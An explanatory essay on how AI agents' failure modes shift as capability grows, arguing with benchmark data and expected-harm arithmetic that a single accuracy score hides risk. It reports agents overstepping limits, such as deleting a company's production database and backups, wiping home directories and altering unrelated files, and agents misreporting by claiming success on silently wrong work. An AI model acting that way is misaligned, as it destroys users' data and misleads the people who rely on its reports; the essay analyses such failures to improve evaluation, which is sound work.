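# How AI agents' failures change with capability, and what a single accuracy score hides about risk

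## What an agent's accuracy score measures

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A language model on its own takes in and produces text, but tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database let it act. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle records. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. They usually publish a single accuracy score, the share of tasks the agent completed.

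A higher accuracy score means that an agent fails less often on the tested tasks, but it does not necessarily mean less harm, because some failures are much more harmful than others. One agent might give up halfway through a task, while another deletes a customer's records and reports success. If the mix of failures changes as agents improve, the score can rise while the remaining failures become more damaging or harder to notice. An argument that the agent is safe enough can therefore stop being valid even if the score does not fall.

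### From one run to a pass rate

The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the model a task, carries out each tool call the model writes, returns the result, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or a limit stops it. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks such as packing a lunch box, switching the harness changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points.

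An item is one scored task or question in a benchmark, with its instructions, starting conditions and criterion for success. The grader is the code, language model or person that applies that criterion after a run. A good grader checks the outcome rather than relying on the agent's own account. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the intended solution.

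The verdicts go into a response table, with agents in rows, items in columns, and a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure. Here are two imaginary agents on five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Agent B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |

The pass rate, or accuracy, is the average of a row. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that using this average already assumes a theory, because it treats every item as equally informative about what the agent can do. Judging whether an agent is capable from the fact that it passed 80% of the items requires an inference that benchmark reports rarely spell out. Other statistical models weight items differently and estimate a latent ability, an unobserved quantity underlying the pattern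 of passes and failures.

There are still good reasons to publish the average. It takes little effort to produce when code does the grading, and Anthropic notes that such grading is fast, objective and reproducible. Anyone can compare the scores of two agents that attempted the same items under the same conditions. The average is also fairly hard to cherry-pick. Once the items and the scoring rule are public, a developer cannot leave failures out of it, whereas a developer who publishes a dozen separate measures can choose which ones to put in the headline. A developer can still run the benchmark several times and report the best run, a practice that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against.

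### What the average leaves out

Pass rates alone don't show how much the sets of tasks that different models complete overlap. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten models on the same 157 planning tasks, which gives a response table of 1,570 entries. The best model completed 126 tasks. Together, the ten models completed 142, including 16 that the best model failed. Only eight tasks were completed by all ten models.

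Equal scores can also come from quite different failures. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents on 500 questions about collections of documents. The human baseline and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 82%, yet they disagreed on 107 items, and their agreement after correction for chance was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Comprehension errors made up 64% of the failures on items that only the humans got wrong, but 43% on items that only the model got wrong, where another 43% were failures to find the right passage. This contrast is between people and a model, though. Among the models, only five of the 500 items were easy for weak models and hard for strong ones, so the pass rate ranked the models sensibly on that benchmark.

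For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of agent runs by hand to study how agents fail. Roig argues that a score of 75% doesn't show whether the other 25% of runs failed at random or systematically, or whether anyone could recover from those failures. Some agents guessed at the structure of a database instead of inspecting it. Others couldn't find what the task named and substituted something similar. Each of these failures is scored as 0, the same as a run that never finishes.

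An accuracy score also hides how severe each failure is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticises mean success rates for counting a harmless formatting error the same as the deletion of files. This would matter less for a chatbot, because its user can read a bad answer and ignore it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that once the model has tools, the same misunderstanding becomes a lasting change to the world, and later steps build on it. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, said that a coding agent had deleted its production database and all the attached backups with a single command. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the resulting outage at 30 hours. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar fault in its own model GPT-5.6,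 which, as The Decoder reported, wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no protective sandbox. OpenAI described such cases as extremely rare. That is probably right, and it is also why they barely affect a pass rate. One deletion in a thousand runs lowers the score by 0.1 percentage points, the same as one run in which the agent stalls.

An accuracy score also doesn't show whether anyone could have noticed a failure. A failure is easy to notice when the agent stops with an error message, and harder when it hands over a wrong result with a cheerful summary. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures these hidden failures separately from the pass rate, as the share of failed runs whose final message claims success. Runs scored as passes may need checking too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More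 Reliable* (2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in its audited runs, three quarters of them irreversible, and warns that a passing run can contain such an action.

Finally, most response tables hold one run per item, and a second run might fill them in differently. The authors of *Embodied First Exam* found that two strong models between them solved 64 tests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed, but they caution that each agent had only one attempt at each test, so some of the difference may be luck. How much luck to expect varies widely:

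- For *ComponentBench* (2026), the small model GPT-5 mini went through the same 278 computer tasks twice. It scored 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks changed their verdict, with gains and losses cancelling out.
- *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five repeat runs on 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 of them at least once, and only 12 every time.
- In *cua-speedrun* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra got full credit on 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and on six tasks in none. Only two tasks varied.

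This matters for risk because consistent failures are easier to plan around. If an agent has a 75% chance of passing every task, it will pass a given task three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). If it always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, it will pass 75% of them three times in a row, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The pass rate also varies by chance from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, single-run pass rates in those tests varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is at least as large as many of the improvements that developers announce.

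Every benchmark run produces most of this detail. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators routinely discard item-level results after computing the aggregate. The paper presents an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, built partly to show that keeping such results is practical. An archive of passes and failures would show which items an agent failed, but evaluators would have to measure separately how badly it failed them.

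### Expected harm at equal accuracy

Engineers have a standard way to put severity back. In the European Commission's text of Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, turns the combination into a sum over everything that might go wrong. For an agent, the things that might go wrong are its failure modes, meaning kinds of failure such as never finishing or deleting data:

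expected harm per task = Σ (probability of failure mode *m* × severity of failure mode *m*)

The probability here is the share of all attempted tasks on which that failure mode occurs. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 1,000 tasks and pass 800. A stalls and never finishes 199 times, and deletes user data once. B stalls 180 times and deletes user data 20 times. If a stall has a severity of 1 and a deletion has a severity of 100, A's total is 199 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 299, and B's is 180 × 1 + 20 × 100 = 2,180. Per task, that is 0.299 for A and 2.18 for B, which is about seven times as high even though both agents have the same accuracy.

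The sevenfold figure depends on the severities, and those are a judgement. Nobody measured that a deletion is as bad as 100 stalls. Published ratings have the same character: *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting and whether anyone could detect the problem in time, and its authors call the results illustrative. The comparison between A and B changes with the judgement as follows:

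| Stalls that one deletion is worth | Agent A | Agent B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 203 | 260 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 299 | 2,180 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,199 | 20,180 | 16.8 |

The row for 4 matches the weights that Rabanser and colleagues use, 0.25 for a low-severity violation and 1 for a high-severity one, if a stall counts as low and a deletion as high. But those weights apply only to runs in which an agent breaks a rule. A stall breaks no rule, so their method would probably leave stalls out and rate B 20 times as harmful as A. B comes out worse under any weights that rate a deletion above a stall, and the choice among those weights changes only how much worse.

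That no longer holds when the agents differ in accuracy. Suppose agent C passes 900 tasks, stalls on 90 and deletes data on 10. C is more accurate than A, but it does more total harm if one deletion is worse than about 12 stalls.

This sum is still a single number, and it shares some of the faults of the average it replaces. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to keep the full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. For agents A and B, that list is the count of stalls and deletions that the calculation started from.

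### Three premises

If passing runs do no harm, expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure. A and B both fail 20% of the time, but the average severity of a failure is about 1.5 for A and 10.9 for B. The claim that a single accuracy score hides risk then rests on three premises, which need separate evidence.

**Accuracy alone doesn't determine risk.** Two agents with equal accuracy can differ in expected harm if one agent's failures are more severe on average. This follows from the arithmetic, which can't show whether real agents differ in this way, or by how much. If the average failure were about equally severe for every agent, the pass rate would rank them well by risk.

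**Error profiles change with capability.** An agent's error profile records how often each failure mode occurs. The agent's score and the total harm it causes can both rise only if the average severity of its failures grows faster than their number shrinks. Some evidence suggests that error profiles can instead improve with capability. On a customer-service benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable model from each developer broke the fewest rules. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 reports tests for accidental destruction of data under a separate heading, and its later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes the newer model as significantly less likely to take destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol.

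**Safety arguments depend on how an agent fails.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A case that relies on staff to catch an agent's mistakes holds up while the agent mostly stalls, but weakens if the agent starts to return wrong results that look finished, even if it fails less often than before. The same change would not weaken a case that relies on a sandbox from which no action can do damage.

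## Failure modes and how to count them

To find out whether agents fail differently as they become more capable, we have to sort failed runs into failure modes and count each one. For example, *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 spreadsheet-editing tasks. GPT-5 mini, a small model, failed 92 of them. It never finished 39, returned wrong values on 26, and produced a wrong chart or no chart on 17. The other ten failures were mostly wrong number formats and wrong pivot tables, which are summaries that a spreadsheet program builds from raw data.

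The frequencies in an error profile are shares of all runs, not just failed ones. GPT-5 mini did not finish 17.6% of the 221 tasks, returned wrong values on 11.8%, got the chart wrong on 7.7% and failed in some other way on 4.5%. These shares add up to its failure rate of 41.6%, and the expected-harm sum uses them as its probabilities.

A failure regime is a range of capability over which one failure mode accounts for most failures. The older GPT-3.5 never finished in 59% of its failures, so it was in a regime of unfinished runs. But the label depends on how finely the researcher divides the modes. No mode on the list accounts for half of GPT-5 mini's failures. If the researcher merges wrong values, charts, formats and pivot tables into one mode called "finished but wrong", that mode accounts for more than half.

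### What makes some failures worse than others

A silent failure is a failed run that the agent reports as finished, with no visible sign of the error. Chen and colleagues call a failure detectable if some part of the task never finished or a required item, such as a chart, is missing from the workbook, and silent otherwise. By that test, 52 of GPT-5 mini's failures were silent and 40 were detectable. The distinction is rough because silent failures include both a chart of the wrong type, which anyone who opens the workbook might spot, and a wrong total deep in a long column, which almost everybody would miss.

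Whether an error gets noticed also depends on who reads the answer. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on electrical engineering tasks, and one failed solution gave a fault current (the surge during a short circuit) a thousand times too small. Trashchenkov points out that the agent's explanation can read well despite an error like this, which shows up only when someone recomputes the physics. An engineer might spot the wrong number at a glance, but a client probably wouldn't.

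Whether anyone can undo a failure depends as much on the agent's environment as on the agent. The harness in the spreadsheet study copied each workbook before the agent started, so the original survived even the worst run. At PocketOS, the agent's command deleted the backups along with the database. If the company had kept another copy elsewhere, the same command would have done far less damage.

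An agent can also fail within the task, by leaving the requested work missing or wrong, or outside it, by changing something nobody asked it to touch. A grader that only compares the requested file with a reference copy won't detect changes elsewhere. The agents in Roig's study had 29 tools, including commands that delete directories and push code to a remote repository, though none of the tasks needed the repository tools. Removing unneeded tools from the harness is an easy way to rule out some of these failures.

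### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or guess. An accuracy score gives zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong guess. However, a user will look elsewhere after reading "I don't know" but may act on a confident wrong answer.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this difference. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test, removing questions that had become too easy and revising ambiguous or erroneous ones. The company publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as follows:

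hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The figures for autumn 2026 range from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

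Despite its name, the hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not get right. To learn how often a user would get a wrong answer, one also needs the accuracy. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score too, which amounts to the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of the three figures determine the third, so a little arithmetic fills in the table:

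| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, in which each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Fable 5.1 answered 20 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but it also gave wrong answers about ten times as often. Fable 5.1 would be better for someone who can easily check its answers, while someone who has to act on them unchecked would probably prefer Argon.

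Guessing can rise or fall as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Carbon has more knowledge than Argon but also guesses more.

The figures don't carry over directly to agents, because these questions test what a model can recall and an agent with a search tool could look up many of the answers. The nearest equivalent for an agent is giving up on a task. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, each model in two harnesses. They describe GPT-5.4 as tending either to solve a hard task quickly or to give up on it. It gave up more readily in the general-purpose harness Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's own Codex, which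 suggests that the harness can influence whether an agent gives up.

### How people and models label runs

Code can detect that a run never finished. For most other failure modes, someone has to read the run record, the log of everything the model wrote and every tool result it received. Roig did this without a fixed list, noting patterns as they came up and then checking whether patterns from later models also occurred in earlier ones. This is a good way to find unexpected failures, but another reader might well have chosen different categories. A fixed list makes studies easier to compare. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) used a list called MAST to label 310 runs of agents investigating computer outages. MAST has 14 failure modes, drawn from an analysis of more than 1,600 earlier runs.

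Reading records of agents' runs is slow because a single record can be very long. In Roig's study, one was typically tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Researchers therefore have people label a sample and use a model as a judge to label the rest. Shi and colleagues had two experienced annotators independently label 200 runs using 12 failure modes. They then calibrated Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and used it to label 6,028 runs.

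The two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.66, and the judge agreed with the reference labels with a kappa of 0.51. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each labeller marks a given failure mode as present in 20% of runs. If they marked runs at random at that rate, they would still agree on 68% of them (0.2² + 0.8²). A kappa of 0.66 then corresponds to agreement on 89% of runs, and 0.51 to agreement on 84%. Most of that agreement comes from runs in which neither labeller marked the failure mode. When one labeller marks a run, the other would also mark it about 73% of the time at a kappa of 0.66 and about 61% of the time at 0.51.

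Kappa was below 0.5 for six of the 12 failure modes, which Shi and colleagues merged into a category called "Others". Wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and broken hidden tests were the most common of the remaining modes. That ranking is probably reliable, but the exact percentages are less so. Labelling thousands more runs wouldn't fix this, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the judge's bias.

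The bias is worst for rare failures. If a failure mode occurs in 2% of runs, and a judge catches 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs, it will flag 6.5% of all runs. That is more than three times the true rate, and most of the flags will be false alarms. Data deletion is rare and severe, so it makes more sense to check the state of the files with code than to use a judge.

A judge's verdicts also depend on what it is asked. Chen and colleagues' system used a model to review each step the agent took. When they asked it whether the workbook now satisfied the current part of the task, its verdict was negative 76% of the time, largely because the agent still had steps left to take. When they asked only whether the latest action had achieved its own purpose, negative verdicts fell to 4%. The second version of the system also handled rejected steps differently, so the change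 of question may not explain the whole drop.

Even with perfect labels, a single run can fail in several ways, so the percentages for the separate failure modes can add up to well over 100%. Sebin and colleagues found an average of 2.6 failure modes in each failed run by Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 in each failed run by the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some labels do not mark failures at all. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of the successful runs by another model, Kimi K2, because engineers often confirm that a repair has worked by checking the same measurement twice. Sebin and colleagues also list "incorrect verification" as a fatal flaw in one place and a recoverable one in another. Chen and colleagues avoided double counting by giving each failed task exactly one failure mode.

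### Tasks that every agent fails

Some failures are caused by the benchmark. If a task has a broken environment or a grader that rejects correct answers, every agent will fail it, usually in the same way. When capable agents fail a task in different ways, the task is probably distinguishing between them as intended. Trashchenkov proposes treating a unanimous, identical failure as a sign of a faulty task or grader until someone has inspected it.

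One case from the power benchmark shows why this is worth doing. The task was to locate a damaged section of a network from sensor readings and customer complaints. Three agents, built on different models, all named the same section, which matched both the readings and the complaints. The grader accepted only a different section, which contradicted the readings. Its code had an off-by-one error, so its answer required a sensor beyond the damage to register a current that could not reach it. The benchmark's automatic self-check missed the error because the reference solution came from the same code as the grader.

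A task that every agent fails is suspect, but not necessarily faulty. All three agents also failed a task about scheduling energy storage in the same way, but Trashchenkov inspected the task and found nothing wrong with it; the agents shared a weakness. Trashchenkov adds that the method is less useful on hard benchmarks, where agents often fail the same tasks even when the tasks are sound.

Faulty tasks are common among the hardest benchmark tasks. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that leading models rarely solved, and their human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks from the benchmark GAIA2, the converted version never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. A task from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, required exact strings that were not in its instructions. In an error profile,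 the GAIA2 tasks would inflate the count of unfinished runs, and the SWE-bench Pro task would inflate the count of wrong outputs.

Impossible tasks distort failure counts more as agents improve. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are impossible. They make up 5% of the failures for an agent that fails 400 tasks, but a third for an agent that fails 60. What looks like a new pattern of failure in the stronger agent may therefore come from errors in the benchmark.

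The spreadsheet study could have this problem. GPT-5 failed 86 tasks, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-3.5 both failed the same 81 of them. Chen and colleagues report no audit of those 81, and some may be faulty. The study also has a smaller fault that can inflate scores, since 20 of its 221 tasks count as passed if the agent leaves the workbook untouched.

### Shares and rates in the spreadsheet study

Chen and colleagues ran the same spreadsheet system with three OpenAI models. Their main results on failure are percentages of failed tasks, and multiplying by the number of failures gives approximate counts:

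| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 42.1% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Failed tasks, of 221 | 128 | 92 | 86 |
| Never finished, share of failures | 59% | 42% | 30% |
| Never finished, number of tasks | 75 | 39 | 26 |
| Wrong values, share of failures | 24% | 28% | 34% |
| Wrong values, number of tasks | 31 | 26 | 29 |
| All other failures, number of tasks | 22 | 27 | 31 |

The number of tasks with wrong values stayed almost flat as models got stronger, at 31, 26 and 29, while unfinished runs fell by about two thirds. Wrong values became a larger share of failures because there were fewer failures of other kinds, not because wrong values became more common. Chen and colleagues write that with a stronger model, more of what remains is silent error, which is correct as a statement about shares.

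The relation between the two measures is simple:

rate of a failure mode = its share of failures × overall failure rate

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the failure rate fell from 57.9% to 38.9%. Wrong values rose from 24% to 34% of failures, but they would have had to exceed 35.7% to become more frequent overall. A rising share of failures therefore doesn't establish a rising rate until it is multiplied by the overall failure rate. Expected harm depends on rates, though shares can help an engineer who knows that a run failed decide where to look first.

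Silent failures include wrong charts and formats as well as wrong values. Chen and colleagues give a full count of them only for GPT-5 mini. For the other two models, counting every failure except the unfinished runs gives an upper estimate of about 53 for GPT-3.5 and 60 for GPT-5. The same method gives 53 for GPT-5 mini. The difference of seven tasks could easily be luck, though it might reflect a slight increase. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 differ by only six passes, which Chen and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

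The study does show that going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 removed many visible failures but few if any silent ones. Someone who judged the system by its error messages would greatly overestimate how much it had improved. GPT-5 also wasn't in a clear failure regime on the original list of modes, since wrong values were only slightly more common than unfinished runs (34% versus 30%).

### Making silent failures visible

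The mix of silent and visible failures isn't fixed by the model. Chen and colleagues kept GPT-5 mini and changed the system around it, adding two components separately and then together. One is a manager that splits the instruction into subtasks and gives each a limited number of steps. The other is the reviewer that checks every step. Converting their percentages into tasks gives:

| System, all with GPT-5 mini | Passed | Silent failures | Visible failures |
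|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 122 | 73 | 26 |
| Agent and manager | 125 | 55 | 41 |
| Agent and reviewer | 132 | 78 | 11 |
| Agent, manager and reviewer | 129 | 52 | 40 |

Adding the manager to the agent alone raised the pass rate by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.68). It also cut silent failures from 33% of tasks to 25%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.010). Most of the silent failures that disappeared became visible failures, not passes. When an agent works on one long instruction, it can skip a part and still report that it has finished. When the work is split into subtasks, a subtask that runs out of steps leaves a record that the system can show to the user.

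Splitting a task does harm when a single operation could have done the whole job. The system's tools could build a pivot table in one call, and on the 39 tasks involving pivot tables, the manager lost three passes and gained none. These numbers are small, but they fit Chen and colleagues' explanation that splitting helps only when the agent can't do the work in one step.

The agent with the reviewer alone was the most accurate system, but it also had the most silent failures. It passed three more tasks than the full system and returned 26 more workbooks that were wrong with no sign of an error. If a visible failure has a severity of 1 and a silent failure a severity of *s*, the total harm is 11 + 78*s* for the more accurate system and 40 + 52*s* for the full one. The more accurate system therefore does more harm when *s* exceeds about 1.1. For a spreadsheet that feeds into a budget or accounts,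 a silent wrong number is surely more than 1.1 times as bad as a visibly unfinished task.

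## Whether stronger agents fail in different ways

Four benchmark studies report that weak and strong agents fail in different ways. Weak agents tend to fail at the basics, such as calling a tool correctly or finishing the task, while strong agents tend to finish but get something wrong. The evidence for more specific differences is weaker. One study claims the sharpest divide between strong and weak agents, but its tables better fit the explanation that models from the same developer fail in similar ways.

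### Weak agents fail at the basics

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran models from seven developers on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the simulation. A language model judged each run against a human-written rubric, and expert evaluators sorted the failed runs by cause. Ritchie and colleagues arrange the causes in five levels: using tools, planning, adapting when a plan goes wrong, keeping to the facts of the case, and common sense.

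Amazon's Nova 1 Pro completed 4% of the tasks and often made basic mistakes. When a task asked for customers in the gold loyalty tier, it searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold". Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19%. In one task, it made the right calls in the right order but searched for the brand "Vortex Labs" when the database had "VortexLabs", and it concluded from the empty result that the shop didn't carry the product. GPT-5 completed 57%, and its typical failures were subtler. In one task, it had to find support tickets about returns, and it missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived.

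These examples are convincing individually, but Ritchie and colleagues leave counting the failures at each level to future work. Strong models also occasionally failed at lower levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once searched for a customer using an email address it had made up, and recovered only when the search failed.

Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, do give counts. They ran nine models once each on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and emailing a colleague about it. An agent could take up to 30 steps, although the reference solutions need only two to five. Code checked most of the results, and a language model judged the emails and notes. The code also checked whether the agent had changed any file that the task didn't concern. All the figures below are percentages of runs attempted:

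| Model | Passed the task check | Ran out of steps | Changed an unrelated file | Passed, but changed an unrelated file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3 | 10 | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 17 | 18.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58.5 | 19 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.7 | 17 | 26.1 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.3 | 25 | 34.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9 | 34 | 41.3 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 52 | 50.4 | 12.7 |
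| Qwen-3-4B | 23.5 | 55 | 52.0 | 11.9 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 21.5 | 58 | 49.8 | 10.7 |

Ranaldi and colleagues also labeled each failed run with a single failure mode. The stronger models failed most often by producing wrong output, and the smallest models by running out of steps, which made up 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. When they raised the limit from 30 steps to 50 for six of the models, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points, because the agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits.

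On this benchmark, the more harmful kind of failure was rarer in more capable models. The three weakest models changed unrelated files in about half of their runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 17.5%. But the share of runs where the work looks right and something else is damaged (last column) rises with capability and then falls. Mid-range agents complete the task often enough to pass the check, but they still often cause damage along the way. Replacing EuroLLM-9B with Llama 3.3 70B would nearly double the pass rate and increase this hidden damage by more than half. Replacing Llama with Gemini 3.1 Pro would bring the damage back down.

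*Embodied First Exam*, the benchmark of physical tasks, also shows that basic errors make up a smaller share of failures in stronger agents. It divides 427 tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge and putting a tomato inside. AI models labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong and what visibly happened. In the settings that imitate a real robot, the five weaker agents never made the contact they needed, for instance closing a gripper on empty air, in 17 to 24% of their failed attempts, compared with 7 to 10% for the three strongest agents.

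All eight agents faced the same tests, so the counts behind these shares are roughly comparable. Each of the three strongest agents failed this way on about 30 attempts, and each of the other five on about 70 to 115. The rate of this failure therefore fell along with its share, whereas the rate of wrong values in the spreadsheet study barely changed.

### Early failures hide later ones

An agent that fails early in a task doesn't reach the later stages, where it might also have failed. Ritchie and colleagues note that weak models rarely reached the point where common sense was the main obstacle, because more basic failures stopped them first. So when a stronger agent fails in a new way, the cause may be a weakness that weaker agents also had but that their earlier failures hid.

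Suppose a task has two stages, and any agent that reaches the second stage has a 20% chance of failing there. A weak agent fails the first stage 60% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at stage 1 | 60% of runs | 10% of runs |
| Fails at stage 2 | 8% of runs | 18% of runs |
| Passes | 32% of runs | 72% of runs |
| Stage 2 failures as a share of all failures | 12% | 64% |

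The two agents are equally good at stage 2, yet the strong one appears to be in a different failure regime. The general relation is:

rate of a late failure = probability of reaching the stage × probability of failing once there

*Embodied First Exam* contains a real case. The most accurate agent, GPT-6 Astra, lost its hold on an object in a larger share of its failures than any other agent did. Whether that makes it clumsy depends on the denominator, as a comparison with the least accurate agent shows:

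| Lost holds | GPT-6 Astra | GLM 5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failed attempts | 17.4% | 10.8% |
| Number of attempts, approximately | 55 | 51 |
| Share of grasping stages reached | 5.6% | 9.8% |

GPT-6 Astra looks worse when measured by failures. The two are about level when measured by attempts, and GPT-6 Astra is better when measured by opportunities, because it reached many more stages at which it could drop something. Its advantage over the other seven agents combined is less certain (5.6% against 7.5%, with a 95% interval for the difference that just includes zero).

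Masking weakens the claim that strong agents have new weaknesses, but it doesn't remove the risk. In the two-stage example, late failures become more than twice as common per run. If the late stage is when the agent sends the payment or carries the glass, harm can rise even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. Rule-breaking in *Embodied First Exam* may be an example. GPT-6 Astra violated a task's rules in 4.4 of every 100 attempts and Qwen3.8 Max in 4.5, although GPT-6 Astra solved nine times as many of the main tests.

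Labelling rules can hide failures too. *Embodied First Exam* usually assigns a failed attempt to the earliest mistake that the agent didn't correct. Ranaldi and colleagues allow one label per run, so a run that damaged a file and then ran out of steps is counted under only one of those failures. EuroLLM-9B ran out of steps in 58% of its runs, but only about 38% of its runs have that label. At most 11% were full successes, which is too few to explain the gap, so some runs that ran out of steps without fully succeeding must have received a different label. Ranaldi and colleagues' separate check for changed files avoids this problem because it covers every run. It also shows that a weak agent can do damage even when it fails at the basics.

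### Two regimes or two families

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, make the strongest claim that stronger agents fail in different ways. They tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Each scenario requires a known sequence of tool calls, and about a third contain planted hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the runs and sorted the failures into five types. Naik and colleagues conclude that failures fall into two regimes, with stronger models leaving out required calls and weaker models choosing the wrong tool or repeating a call that isn't working.

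Their own tables don't fit this well. The table below averages their results over three harnesses and converts the shares of failures into approximate rates per run:

| Model | Score | Omitted calls, share of failures | Omitted calls, per run | Wrong or repeated calls, share of failures | Wrong or repeated calls, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.2 | 47% | 12% | 36% | 9% |
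| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | 53% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.9 | 57% | 17% | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.6 | 39% | 13% | 44% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.7 | 55% | 18% | 36% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.6 | 37% | 13% | 55% | 20% |

Omitted calls per run show no trend with the score. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, omitted calls least often, and GPT-OSS-120B, the second weakest, omitted them most often. Wrong and repeated calls do tend to be more common among the weaker models, which gives some support to half of the claim. These results don't support the other half, that stronger models become more prone to skipping steps.

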